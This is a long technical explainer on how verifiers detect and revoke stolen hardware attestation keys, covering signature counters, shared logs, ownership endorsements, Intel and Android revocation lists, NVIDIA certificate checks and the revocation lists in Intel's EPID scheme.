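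Such a chip needs a second algorithm that is ready before anyone knows the first is faulty. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) concludes that the country would have suffered far more if the card's firmware had not included several cryptographic libraries. EUCLEAK is a reason to get the spare from a different supplier, since Infineon's RSA and elliptic-curve libraries both had serious flaws. The manufacturer also needs a way to activate the spare on devices already in use, and enough capacity to switch them all within weeks.

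## Detecting stolen keys from duplicate and anomalous attestations

An attestation forged with a stolen key looks genuine on its own. But if the original chip stays in service, two machines sign under one identity, and their attestations may contradict each other. A verifier can detect the contradiction only if it has kept a record of earlier attestations.

### What a verifier should log

For each attestation, a verifier should record the chip's identifier, the time, the network address it came from, the firmware version and the value of any counter in the report. Contradictions in any of these can reveal a copied key, but they can also have innocent causes.

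| Logged item | Contradiction | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier and time | Many more attestations than usual | The owner has started more virtual machines on that server |
| Network address | The chip attests from Frankfurt and, ten minutes later, from Singapore | The owner's traffic goes through a proxy |
| Firmware version | The version rises and then falls | The owner has undone a faulty update |
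| Counter | The value fails to rise | Two messages arrived out of order |

Two attestations from one chip within a minute are not enough to show that its key was stolen, because a server can host many virtual machines and each can request its own report. Checking for unusual network addresses is also a weak test, because a careful thief can send traffic through a rented machine near the original server.

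Firmware versions are harder to fake on AMD's processors, because AMD ties each attestation key to one set of versions. If a thief steals only the key for version 8 and the owner then updates to version 9, the verifier sees version 9 from the chip and version 8 from the thief. A verifier that only enforces a minimum of version 8 would accept both, so it has to compare each report with the previous one for that chip to notice the mismatch.

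### Signature counters

The WebAuthn standard for website logins includes a counter for detecting copies. It protects the keys that people use to log in, not the attestation key, but the method could work for any signing key. W3C's *Web Authentication* describes the procedure:

1. When the owner registers a security key, the key sends a starting value, which the website stores.
2. At each login, the key raises its counter and includes the new value in the signed response.
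3. The website compares the new value with the stored one. If the new value is higher, the website stores it. If it is equal or lower, a copy may exist.

Suppose a thief copies a security key when its counter is at 40. The thief logs in with 41, and the website stores 41. When the owner next logs in, the original key also sends 41, and the website raises an alarm because the value has not risen.

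A thief who has extracted the private key can sign any number, but jumping ahead to 1,000 makes the owner's next login fail, and choosing a number that is too low makes the thief's own login fail. *Signature counters* (2023), a post on cryptographer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, points out that the thief would have to know exactly when the owner logs in to avoid a mismatch indefinitely.

Devices without a counter always send zero. Once a device has sent a higher number, it must not go back to zero, because a copy could otherwise reset its counter and avoid detection (Lundberg, 2022).

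A mismatch doesn't show which device is the copy, or even that a copy exists. W3C also lists a malfunction and responses processed out of order as possible causes. According to ImperialViolet, a website that uses counters should respond to a mismatch by locking the account and investigating. Merely refusing the login achieves little, because the owner in the example would try again with a counter value of 42 and get in, and the mismatch would disappear.

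Websites have mostly failed to follow this advice. Yadav and Seamons (2023), in *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2*, tried to trigger a mismatch on ten popular services and got results from seven. Login.gov did not detect the mismatch, and Facebook only reloaded the page. The other five showed generic errors such as "Unable to verify your security key", and none warned of a possible attack. The researchers also showed GitHub's error message to 80 survey participants, 32 of whom used security keys. Nobody thought it meant an attack, and some blamed dust in the USB slot. Yadav and Seamons also found that a thief who had held the original device could evade the check for a limited number of logins.

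Langley wrote on the blog ImperialViolet that he had never heard of a counter catching an attack. That may be partly because copied security keys are rare, but in an earlier discussion of the draft standard, Langley (2017) called the counter a noisy signal and proposed removing it. Passkeys that synchronise between devices have no counter, since the devices would have to agree on its value. *Passkey has a theft detection feature*, a blog post, blames Apple, Google and Microsoft for breaking the mechanism. W3C still recommends counters in the version of the standard that it published in August 2026.

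Counters might work better in data centres. An attestation key should exist in only one chip, so synchronisation isn't a problem, and the alarm would go to a professional operator who can inspect the machine.

### Keys that change at each contact

A counter is predictable, so a thief can try to stay ahead of it. A server can prevent this by giving the device a new random secret each time they communicate. *Securing RFID systems by detecting tag cloning* (Lehtonen, Ostojic and colleagues, 2009) proposed this for RFID tags, the cheap radio labels that companies attach to goods.

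Suppose a genuine tag and its copy both contain the random number 5812. A reader scans the copy first. The server recognises 5812, replaces it on the copy with 3097 and stores the new number. When a reader later scans the genuine tag, it still presents 5812, so the server detects that two tags have been using one identity. If the genuine tag had been scanned first, the later scan of the copy would have exposed the duplication.

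The same idea can work for a signing key without changing the public key. The device and a server each hold part of the private key, and both must take part in every signature. In a toy version, the complete key is 100, the device holds 30 and the server holds 70. After a signature they agree on a random adjustment, say 5:

device: 30 − 5 = 25  
server: 70 + 5 = 75

The parts still add up to 100, so verification works as before. A copy made before the adjustment still holds 30, and 30 + 75 = 105, so its next signature fails. If the thief had used the copy first, the owner's next signature would have failed instead.

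*Defending Against Attack on the Cloned* (2024) presents a method for the Signal messaging protocol that detects an attacker who controls the network and once had access to all of a user's secret keys. The user's device needs to track only one hash, however many people it communicates with.

Changing secrets can also raise false alarms. If the connection drops after the server has updated but before the device has, a legitimate device looks like an old copy. The server can allow for this by keeping the previous value until the device confirms the new one. A device restored from a backup will also look like a copy.

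Attestation keys that a chip derives from its fuses can't change each time the device contacts a server. For that, the manufacturer would need to add a separate secret in rewritable memory, and the device would have to contact the server that tracks this secret.

### Logs that several verifiers share

If a chip attests only to a hospital and a thief with its key attests only to a bank, each verifier sees a consistent history and neither can detect that the key was copied. Zanetti, Capkun and Juels describe the same problem in supply chains, where counterfeit goods with copied tags can pass unnoticed through "blind zones" without tag readings.

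The hospital and the bank could compare their records, but this becomes impractical with thousands of verifiers. A public log is an alternative. Certificate Transparency, which Google started, uses public logs to expose website certificates that someone has issued with a misused signing key. A log for attestations could work in a similar way:

1. A machine sends its report to the log. The log adds an entry with the chip's identifier, the time and a hash of the report, and returns a signed receipt.
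2. The machine presents the report and the receipt to a verifier, which refuses any report without a receipt.
3. The chip's owner regularly reads the entries for that chip and looks for any that its own machines did not make.

Readers also compare a hash of the whole log, so that its operator can't secretly delete entries or show different versions to different people.

The owner's help is important because a verifier often cannot tell which attestations are legitimate. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018) also relies on the owner. Its server stores people's keys and logs each operation before performing it, so a user can spot operations she did not request. However, a thief who has extracted a key can sign without the server, which leaves no log entry. Verifiers therefore have to reject unlogged attestations. The thief must then either create an entry that the owner can see or give up on those verifiers.

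### False alarms outnumber real copies

Suppose that one million chips each attest once a day, and that a verifier's checks wrongly flag 1 honest attestation in 10,000. The checks will produce about 100 false alarms a day. If thieves are using copies of three chips and the checks catch all three, the staff receive 103 alarms:

real copies / all alarms = 3 / 103 ≈ 3%

Because copies are rare, a check that is right about honest chips 99.99% of the time still produces alarms that are false 97% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in a million, there would be only one false alarm a day, and three in four alarms would be real.

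These numbers make it risky to revoke certificates automatically, because the verifier would cut off about 100 honest chips every day, or up to 36,500 a year. It could instead wait for a second alarm from the same chip within a week. If false alarms occur at random, each flagged chip has about a 7 in 10,000 chance of another one that week, so only about one honest chip would trigger a second alarm every two weeks. But some innocent causes persist, such as a proxy that makes a server appear to move every day. Waiting also gives a thief more time, and it misses a thief who uses the copied key only once.

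Experience with sensor networks suggests that statistical checks are hard to tune. *Replication Attack Mitigations for Static and Mobile WSN* (2011), a survey, describes a method in which sensors tell a base station which keys they use, and the station flags any key used unusually often. According to the survey, the method has high rates of false alarms and missed copies, and malicious sensors might not report honestly.

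In *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets*, Milner, Cremers and colleagues (2017) develop protocols that detect the misuse of a secret without false positives, so that a system could safely revoke it automatically. Counters and changing secrets seem better suited to this than network addresses, provided the system can rule out lost messages and restored backups. Until it can, an operator should suspend a chip and ask its owner about the discrepancy before revoking anything permanently.

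### Tying a chip to its owner

Duplicate detection can catch a stolen key only after its attestations conflict with those of the original device, but checking who owns the chip can stop some thieves at their first attempt. The WireTap and TEE.fail extractions required physical access to a server, which is easiest to get by owning one. A thief could buy a server, extract its key and pose as a cloud provider's machine. The forged attestations would have valid signatures, but they would carry the identifier of the thief's chip, which an ownership check would show does not belong to the provider.

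The simplest defence is a list of known chip identifiers. The verifier rejects any chip not on the list, even if its attestation is otherwise valid. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* surveyed the blockchain networks that responded publicly to the attacks and found that all of them either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

A verifier's list soon goes out of date when a provider adds and retires servers. Signed statements of ownership, which come in several versions, avoid this because the verifier only needs the provider's public key.

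**AMD's VLEK** is an attestation key for a particular cloud provider's machines. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that AMD holds a secret seed for each registered provider and derives VLEKs from it. The provider requests a VLEK for a particular chip and firmware version and installs it, and the chip then signs reports with it instead of its own VCEK. The certificate shows which provider the report came from. The scheme is meant for cloud providers, so a bank with its own servers probably could not use it. A thief who obtained the seed could presumably derive keys for the provider's whole fleet.

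Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) adds a signed statement that a named owner controls a particular machine, without changing the attestation key. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026), a draft standard, defines the format. The verifier accepts the ownership claim only if the platform identifier in the POE exactly matches the one in the attestation. The owner or someone acting for it signs the statement, not Intel, so the verifier must decide separately whether to trust the signer.

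A POE has an expiry date but no revocation mechanism of its own. The draft recommends short lifetimes, although Intel's tool defaults to five years. An owner can issue a group of POEs under one intermediate certificate and cancel them all by revoking that certificate. The owner can also perform a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identifier that does not match the old POE.

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's proposal, lets any organisation sign certificates for its chips, whether they come from Intel, AMD or Arm. It ties each certificate to the chip's identifier because attestation keys change with firmware updates. The organisation also publishes its own revocation list, so it can revoke the certificate of a compromised or sold machine without waiting for the chip vendor. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel's TDX and 5.5 on its SGX, and consulting the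 revocation list added at most another millisecond. Sakurai tested the Arm version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

These checks prove that an organisation has vouched for a chip, but not that the chip is still in the organisation's building or that nobody there has tampered with it. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines and leaves the security of the building and supply chain to the organisation. If someone extracted a key before the organisation bought the server, the thief's forgeries would carry an approved identifier. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's identity before deployment where the hardware allows it.

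An ownership statement also does not protect customers from the owner. *Physical integrity* notes that a malicious insider or a secret legal order could turn the provider's access against them. Proof of Cloud, an alliance that records where chips are, reduces reliance on one company's word by having people from several organisations witness the hardware. Its current method requires someone to verify each processor, which is difficult for a large fleet.

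### Thefts that the records miss

Duplicate detection fails if only one copy of the key is in use. A thief who owns a chip can extract its key and never switch the chip on again. The thief is then the only one signing, so the counter rises normally, the changing secrets stay synchronised and the log contains no conflicting entries. Having owners check the log doesn't help either, because the owner is the thief. Ownership checks catch such a thief only if no trusted organisation has endorsed the chip. If one has, somebody needs to inspect the hardware in person.

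An attacker can also deceive a verifier without stealing a key. In a relay attack, a machine outside the data centre forwards the verifier's nonce to a genuine chip inside and presents the chip's report as its own. Because the report is genuine, its identifier, counter and ownership certificate are all correct. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the report to include a hash of the connection key, as in the earlier hospital example. Sakurai warns that a nonce alone is too weak.

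All these records reduce privacy. Many security keys share one counter across all websites, and Langley noted that two services could recognise the same person by comparing the counter's values over time. A public attestation log would reveal when each server was active. Hashing the chip identifiers would not hide this from anyone who already knew an identifier, because they could compute the same hash. Bronk and colleagues warn that Intel's platform identifier can be used to track a machine, and that a POE reveals the machine's owner to everyone who receives it.

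Batch attestation keys avoid much of this tracking, but they prevent the verifier from spotting duplicates. Intel's EPID offers a compromise in which a verifier can request signatures that it can link to one another without learning which chip made them.

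## Revoking one device's certificate

Duplicate attestations, an owner's complaint or a researcher's report may persuade a vendor that someone has copied a chip's key. The vendor then revokes the certificate for that key, in six steps:

1. Someone gives the vendor evidence of the theft, such as a forged attestation and the certificate that came with it.
2. The vendor decides whether the evidence is good enough to act on.
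3. It adds the certificate's serial number to its revocation list.
4. It signs the new list and publishes it at a fixed web address.
5. Each verifier downloads the list, checks the signature and replaces its old copy.
6. When an attestation next arrives under that certificate, the verifier finds the serial number on the list and rejects the attestation.

### Intel's list for server processors

On an Intel server, Intel certifies a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is unique to the machine and its TCB version. Protected software on the machine uses the PCK to certify an attestation key, which signs the quotes. A thief who has the PCK can create and certify any number of attestation keys, so blocking one of them would achieve little. Intel instead revokes the PCK's certificate, which causes verification to fail for every attestation key that depends on it.

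Intel (2018) set out the format of these certificates and lists in a specification. Intel's root authority certifies two intermediate authorities, one for servers with a single processor package and one for servers with several. Each intermediate authority issues PCK certificates and its own certificate revocation list (CRL), and the root authority has a list as well. All three have the same fields:

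| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Version and signature algorithm | How to read the list and check its signature |
| Issuer | The authority that issued the list |
| Last update | When the authority issued the list |
| Next update | When a newer list is due |
| CRL number | Distinguishes a newer list from an older one |
| Authority key identifier | Which public key to check the signature with |
| Revoked certificates | The certificates that verifiers must reject |
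| Signature | Prevents anyone from altering the list unnoticed |

A verifier checks the revocation list's signature and dates, then searches the list for the PCK certificate's serial number. If the number isn't there, Intel had not revoked the certificate when it issued the list, but may have revoked it since. An attacker who controls the verifier's network connection can't delete an entry without invalidating the signature, but may be able to withhold a newer list until the old one expires.

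Each PCK certificate covers one machine at one TCB level, so a machine can have several certificates over its life. If an attacker may have taken more than one of the machine's keys, Intel has to revoke each key's certificate.

PCK certificates are valid for about seven years, which is too long to wait for a stolen one to expire. Some software ignores expiry dates anyway. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* describes the theft of two NVIDIA code-signing certificates that had expired in 2014 and 2018. Windows still accepted them for drivers, and malware signed with them appeared a day after the leak.

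### TEE.fail and the forging bot

On October 28, 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues announced that they had extracted PCKs from fully updated Intel servers. Their paper, *TEE.fail*, puts the cost of their equipment at under $1,000, although earlier work had suggested about $170,000. Their WireTap attack, disclosed four weeks earlier, had worked only on an older generation of Intel servers. Intel said in its first announcement, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), that the new attack extended to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors.

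According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of the team's forged quotes passed verification with Intel's highest status, "UpToDate", even though it contained nonsensical measurements. The team also attacked a test instance of BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and showed that a dishonest operator could obtain its configuration secrets and profit from seeing other people's transactions early, without being detected.

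Intel repeated in its announcement that its technology is not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and did not mention revocation. It later updated its revocation lists in response to the researchers' forging bot. In a notice, Intel asked verifiers to make sure they had refreshed their lists after 2 pm Pacific time on November 9, 12 days after the researchers' announcement. The notice referred to the list for servers with several processor packages, which Intel did not yet support when it wrote the 2018 specification.

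The bot came with a sample verification tool that included its own copy of the list. Intel warned that this copy was out of date and that the tool would therefore still accept the forged quotes. A verifier that downloaded the list on the morning of November 9 and kept it for the full 30 days would have accepted the bot's quotes until December 9, six weeks after the announcement.

In *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, a blog post about a different flaw, Mithril Security had predicted that Intel would revoke compromised processors automatically, with no need for "updates or manual interventions". That is true for verifiers that refresh their lists often, but Intel's request suggests that it did not expect all verifiers to do so.

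### Android's status list and leaked batch keys

Google decided that CRLs were not flexible enough for Android's attestation keys. Barnes and Willden describe the replacement, a single web address that returns a list of every key that is no longer valid. Each entry has a status, either REVOKED (permanent) or SUSPENDED (temporary), and one of four reasons: a compromised key, a compromised issuing authority, replacement by a newer key, or a software flaw. The list also covers older certificates that still contain a CRL address, so a verifier needs to check only one list.

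A CRL's issuer signs it, so a verifier can safely take a copy from anyone. Android's list relies instead on the encrypted connection to Google's server.

Batch keys have leaked repeatedly. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from a maker of attestation-checking software, explains that some phone manufacturers failed to protect the files containing their attestation keys. Google's certification rules forbid storing these keys unencrypted on phones that go on sale, but automated tests can miss violations. People copied the keys to other devices, whose attestations then passed until Google added the keys to its revocation list.

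People who modify their phones and want them to pass as unmodified trade in leaked keys. Community reports, which A-SIT Plus treats as anecdotal, suggest that a widely shared key often lasts between a few days and two weeks. Many of the keys on sale have already been revoked or soon will be. A key used sparingly can last longer, because heavy reuse is one of the signs that Google looks for. Leaked keys are therefore poorly suited to large malware campaigns, which would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys when tricking people with phishing messages would cost less.

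Revoking a batch key also cuts off the uncompromised phones that share it. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* gives digital car keys as an example of a service their owners could lose. Newer phones are less exposed because they receive short-lived certificates over the internet.

A verifier can block a key without waiting for Google. A-SIT Plus recommends that services with stricter needs also keep their own revocation lists. A bank, for example, could then block a key as soon as its staff saw it for sale. The bank would turn away its own customers with phones from that batch, but would not affect other services.

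### How verifiers check NVIDIA's certificates

NVIDIA's verifiers check certificates individually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) instead of downloading a list. The verifier sends a certificate's serial number, and NVIDIA's server returns a signed response of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample response in NVIDIA's documentation is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier that stores such a response can be up to a day out of date, compared with a month for Intel's lists.

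The verifier can include a nonce in its request, so that an attacker on the network cannot substitute an earlier "good" answer that has not yet expired. The nonce is optional, and the sample command in NVIDIA's documentation leaves it out.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the company's verification software reports after a check. It examines the certificate chain of the graphics processor and also the chains behind the two signed files of reference values, one for the driver and one for the firmware. For each chain it reports:

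- the expiry date and whether the certificates are valid, expired, invalid or revoked
- the OCSP answer, whether its nonce matches and whether its signature is valid
- the reason for any revocation

The software also confirms that the firmware identity in the processor's certificate matches the one in the attestation report. If NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold, which is a temporary form of revocation, the result includes a warning.

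Other companies' verifiers still depend on NVIDIA for this information. Intel's verification service can check NVIDIA's processors on Intel's own premises, but Intel says the service still gets the certificate status and reference values from NVIDIA. A verifier without an internet connection needs another way to get them.

A "good" result from a certificate check on a graphics processor does not prove that the processor is in the machine the verifier is communicating with. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer and presented it as their own. They could then run AI workloads with no hardware protection while appearing to have it, as The Hacker News (2025) also reported. In these systems the verifier relies on protected software on the main processor to authenticate the graphics processor, and the researchers had forged that software's attestation with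 an Intel key. NVIDIA's certificate check worked correctly. The certificate to revoke was Intel's, because revoking the graphics processor's certificate would have made attestation fail on a machine whose key was never stolen.

### What counts as proof

A failed attestation is poor evidence that someone has stolen a key, because healthy devices can fail and a thief with a stolen key takes care to produce attestations that pass. NVIDIA reported in an advisory that some of its Hopper processors failed attestation after a routine repair. The repair permanently switched off a faulty memory channel, which changed the processor's measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the new values. Keylime, an open-source system that monitors servers through attestation, issues a revocation notice when it classifies a machine as untrustworthy. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment in which unexpected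 operating-system updates caused attestation failures on healthy machines.

The best evidence is a signature that only a thief could have made. Researchers who had earlier obtained secret keys from Secret Network's main network used one of them to sign a "Proof of Compromise" message, and then disposed of the keys, according to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*. The same idea could work for attestation keys:

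1. A researcher tells the vendor that they have a chip's key.
2. The vendor sends the researcher a fresh random number.
3. The researcher returns a validly signed attestation with that number in the measurement field.

A genuine chip fills the measurement field with a hash of the software it has loaded, so an honest owner could not make it match a number the vendor has just chosen. The TEE.fail quote with nonsensical measurements was close to a proof of this kind. Putting the vendor's number in the field reserved for user data would prove nothing, because any honest owner can do that.

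Most people who discover a theft can't offer a signed proof because they don't have the key. A bank, for example, may see only that one chip seems to be in two places. NVIDIA has a page for reporting compromises, and Intel invites anyone who suspects misuse to contact its product security team, though its notice doesn't specify how much evidence it requires. A vendor that always demanded a signed proof would fail to act on many real thefts, but if it revoked certificates on suspicion alone, a company could disable a competitor's servers with a false report.

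With a temporary status, a vendor can use both standards, suspending a certificate on strong circumstantial evidence and revoking it permanently once the vendor has proof. The vendor should demand stronger evidence before suspending a batch key, because a mistake would affect every device that shares it.

### Attestations accepted before the revocation

Suppose a thief copies a key on March 1, the vendor revokes its certificate on November 9, and a verifier refreshes its list on November 20. Every attestation that the verifier accepted under that certificate between March 1 and November 20 is in doubt.

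One policy is to let decisions made before a revocation stand. *Aegon* (2026) proposes that AI agents on Android phones sign receipts for the web content they read. If Google revokes a phone's attestation key, new receipts from that phone fail, but receipts a publisher has already verified remain valid. This is reasonable when each receipt is worth little and reopening old accounts would cost more than the fraud.

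It is a poor policy for access to secrets. A hospital that sent patient records to a thief in June can't get them back by rejecting the thief in November. It should search its log for every attestation under the revoked certificate, identify what it released in response, and replace any passwords or encryption keys included. To do this, it needs to know when the theft may have happened. The general standard for CRLs has an optional field for the date from which a key was suspect, but often nobody knows that date, and it is then safest to assume the key was never secret.

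When a device signs receipts offline and submits them later, the verifier should also rely on the date it received each receipt, not the date written on it. Whoever holds the key sets the written date, so a thief can backdate a receipt to before the theft. If the verifier chose the nonce for an attestation, its own records show when the exchange took place.

Revoking a device's certificate does not make stolen keys secret again. Chuang and colleagues also obtained Secret Network's master key, which all its validating machines share, by attacking one of those machines directly, without forging an attestation. The network would have had to replace the master key even if that machine's certificate had been revoked.

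### Who can appeal

Revocation affects the device's owner most, but the owner has few grounds to contest it. Copying a key may leave no mark on the chip, so nobody can prove that the key wasn't copied. The owner can show that the vendor listed the wrong serial number, or that a proxy made the chip seem to be in two places. These arguments fail if the vendor has a signed proof of compromise, in which case a new key would help the owner more than an appeal.

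Intel's notice explains how to report a stolen key but gives owners no procedure for contesting a revocation. Barnes and Willden's account of Android's list doesn't describe one either, although the SUSPENDED status would make it easy to act on a successful appeal.

Revoking a batch key affects thousands of people, few of whom know that their phone shares a key. The manufacturer could appeal on their behalf, but it may be the company that leaked the key. The phones' owners would probably gain more from advance notice and a replacement key than from a hearing.

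### Stolen keys that nobody has used

A vendor can't list a key that it doesn't know is stolen. In a question on Intel's support forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod raised the case of second-hand processors. A previous owner could extract a processor's key, sell the processor, and use the key months or years later. Until then, there would be no forged attestations to report.

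A thief could also stockpile keys. If someone extracted keys from 50 servers and used them one at a time, and each worked for 12 days before the vendor revoked it, the stock would last 600 days, even if the vendor and all the verifiers made no mistakes.

Attackers will still be able to steal attestation keys from the processors that TEE.fail affected. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption that made the attack possible. If Intel revoked the certificates of every affected processor, it would have no fix to offer honest owners. Chuang and colleagues suggest that verifiers instead accept only processors known to be in physically secure places.

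## Revoking a member of an anonymous group in Intel's EPID

A certificate revocation list contains serial numbers, so a verifier can use it only if each attestation shows which device made it. This also lets verifiers recognise a person's computer every time it attests. Intel designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) to avoid this. With EPID, a chip proves that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which member it is, and Intel can still exclude a member whose key has been stolen.

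EPID grew out of direct anonymous attestation (DAA), a scheme for the security chips called TPMs. DAA can exclude a stolen key if the thief publishes it. If the thief keeps it private, a verifier has to make every chip use a fixed pseudonym and block the suspicious one, which also lets the verifier link each honest chip's visits. In *Enhanced Privacy ID*, Brickell and Li (2007) set out to revoke unpublished keys without this loss of privacy. Their follow-up paper, *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (2010), cut the private key from 670 bytes to 129 and the signature from 2,800 bytes to 257.

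### Joining the group and signing

In the 2010 version, a chip joins a group in three steps:

1. The chip picks a random secret number *f*. It sends the issuer *C* = h₁^f · h₂^y′, where h₁ and h₂ are public and y′ is another random number that hides *f*. It also proves that it knows both numbers.
2. The issuer picks random numbers *x* and y″. With its secret issuing key γ, it computes *A* = (g₁ · C · h₂^y″)^(1/(x+γ)), where g₁ is also public.
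3. The issuer returns *A*, *x* and y″. The chip adds y′ and y″ to get *y*, and keeps (*A*, *x*, *y*) as its membership certificate for *f*.

Each member therefore has its own private key, consisting of *f* and the certificate, and the issuer never sees *f*. The members share only a public key, which verifiers use to check any member's signature. Unlike with a batch key, extracting one chip's private key reveals nothing about the others.

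Showing the certificate would identify the chip, so the chip disguises *A* with a fresh random factor each time it signs. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier of a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. Here the statement is that the chip has a valid certificate for some secret *f*, and that the same *f* satisfies

K = B^f

The signature includes the base *B* and the pseudonym *K*. If the chip picks a new random base for each signature, its pseudonym changes every time and nobody can link its signatures. If it always uses the same base with one verifier, that verifier sees the same pseudonym each time.

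A toy version uses arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts:

| Base *B* | Pseudonym of a chip with *f* = 7 | Pseudonym of a chip with *f* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2⁷ = 128 → 13 | 2⁴ = 16 |
| 3 | 3⁷ = 2,187 → 2 | 3⁴ = 81 → 12 |

With numbers this small, anyone could find *f* by trying every exponent. The full-size scheme has about 2²⁵⁶ possible exponents, and nobody knows a feasible way to compute *f* from *B* and *K*.

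Brickell and Li define anonymity with a game in which the attacker plays the issuer. The attacker chooses two chips, receives a signature from one of them and has to guess which one signed. Under a standard mathematical assumption, no feasible attacker can do noticeably better than chance. The attacker may not obtain either chip's private key, a restriction that became important when Intel deployed the scheme.

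### The three revocation lists

If a stolen key becomes public, Intel can add its secret number f′ to a private-key revocation list. The verifier computes B^f′ for each number on the list and compares the result with *K*. In the toy example, a signature with base *B* = 3 and pseudonym *K* = 2 matches f′ = 7, so the verifier rejects it.

This check also works on old signatures, so once f′ is public, anyone can identify everything the chip ever signed. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty for revoked devices, although it may penalize an owner whose key someone else extracted. The hospital from the earlier examples could also use the check to search its records for every attestation made with the stolen key.

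The signature revocation list is for cases where a thief keeps the stolen key private. Brickell and Li imagine a server that gives each genuine chip its own key for decrypting protected media. A thief uses a stolen EPID key to obtain a media key and builds it into copying software. The server's operator finds the software, extracts the media key and looks up the EPID signature used to obtain it. Intel can then put that signature's base and pseudonym, (B₁, K₁), on the list without learning *f*.

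From then on, every chip in the group has to prove with each new signature that it did not make the listed one. Swami (2017), in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, reports that Intel's code uses a method by Camenisch and Shoup. In outline, the chip picks a fresh random number *r* and computes

(B₁^f / K₁)^r

The chip proves that it used the same *f* in this calculation as in its current signature. If that *f* made the listed signature, then B₁^f equals K₁ and the result is 1 for any *r*. For any other chip, the result is a random-looking number other than 1, which doesn't reveal *f*.

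Suppose the list contains (3, 2) from the toy example. The chip with *f* = 4 computes 12 / 2 = 6 and, with *r* = 3, gets 6³ = 216, which reduces to 9, so it passes. The chip with *f* = 7 gets 2 / 2 = 1 and fails, as does a thief with a copy of its key.

The third list revokes whole groups. According to *OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019), Intel grouped machines by processor type and TCB version, and each group contained millions of machines. Revoking a group makes attestation fail for every machine in it. This is reasonable when a flaw affects every member and patched machines can join a new group, as in TCB recovery. It is also the only remedy if someone steals the issuing key γ, as with any stolen certificate-issuing key.

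Intel ran an online service that checked all three lists and returned a different status for each:

| List | What Intel has to know | Who loses attestation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-key | The stolen number *f* | The chip with that key | KEY_REVOKED |
| Signature | A signature that the thief made | The chip whose key made it | SIGNATURE_REVOKED |
| Group | That it can no longer trust the group | Every member | GROUP_REVOKED |

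The service also returned a milder result, GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, for groups with old firmware but no known compromise. The verifier then decided whether to trust those machines.

### The cost of a signature list with 1,000 entries

The private-key list costs the chip nothing, and the verifier has to do one exponentiation (raising a number to a large power) for each entry. The signature list is more expensive because both sides have work to do. Brickell and Li count four exponentiations to sign with an empty list, plus three for each entry. The verifier needs three exponentiations and a slower operation called a pairing, plus two exponentiations for each entry. For a list of *n* entries:

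signer: 4 + 3n  
verifier: 3 + 2n, and one pairing

Combining the proofs into one batch reduces the cost per entry to two for the signer and one for the verifier.

| Entries | Signer | Verifier | Signer, batched | Verifier, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 34 | 23 | 24 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 3,004 | 2,003 | 2,004 | 1,003 |
| 2,000 | 6,004 | 4,003 | 4,004 | 2,003 |

Batching saves a good deal of work, but the total still grows in proportion to the length of the list. If an exponentiation took a millisecond (an invented figure), a chip would need 4 milliseconds to sign with an empty list and about 3 seconds with 1,000 entries and separate proofs. The chip also has to receive the list. In Intel's service, *B* and *K* took 64 bytes each, so 1,000 pairs come to 128,000 bytes. Intel kept a separate list for each group, so chips did not have to handle entries from other groups.

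A single stolen key can account for many entries on the revocation list. One entry is enough to exclude the thief, but when each signature has a new random base, Intel can't tell whether two suspicious signatures came from the same key. Swami points out that a thief can keep signing until Intel catches up, and that Intel then has to list all the suspicious signatures. One thief could therefore slow down every honest chip in a group of millions. If a verifier requires a fixed base, the thief's signatures all have the same pseudonym and need only one entry.

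Brickell and Li accepted these drawbacks because they expected revocation to be rare. Their comparison with a competing scheme used a revocation list of only 10 entries. EPID authenticates the device, not its user, so a stolen or resold computer needs no revocation. They also assumed that extracting a key from hardware would require a physical attack and that such attacks would not scale. The cheap TEE.fail extractions later made that look optimistic, although the Intel servers involved used a different attestation scheme.

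The chip also has to use the newest list, so that a thief cannot sign against an old one that does not yet contain the stolen key. The verifier fetches the list from Intel and passes it to the chip, which includes its proofs in the attestation. If Intel has since published a newer list, its service returns a "version mismatch" and the chip has to attest again.

### Thefts that none of the lists reaches

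To revoke one chip, Intel needs either the chip's private key or a signature it can attribute to the thief. It therefore cannot revoke the chip if the thief never publishes the key and never arouses suspicion.

Even when Intel learns of a fraud, it may not be able to tell which signature was responsible. In the media example, the operator could trace the theft because the server had given each chip a different key. If a service instead gave every genuine chip the same secret, and that secret appeared online after 50,000 attestations, any of those signatures might be the thief's. Putting all of them on the revocation list would exclude the honest chips that made the others, and every remaining member would have to produce 50,000 proofs for each new attestation.

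With random bases, EPID also hides the duplicate attestations that can expose a copied per-device key. A thief with one stolen key can then pose as 1,000 different members of the group, as with a batch key. A fixed base lets the verifier that uses it detect duplicates and count chips again, but it also lets that verifier recognise honest chips.

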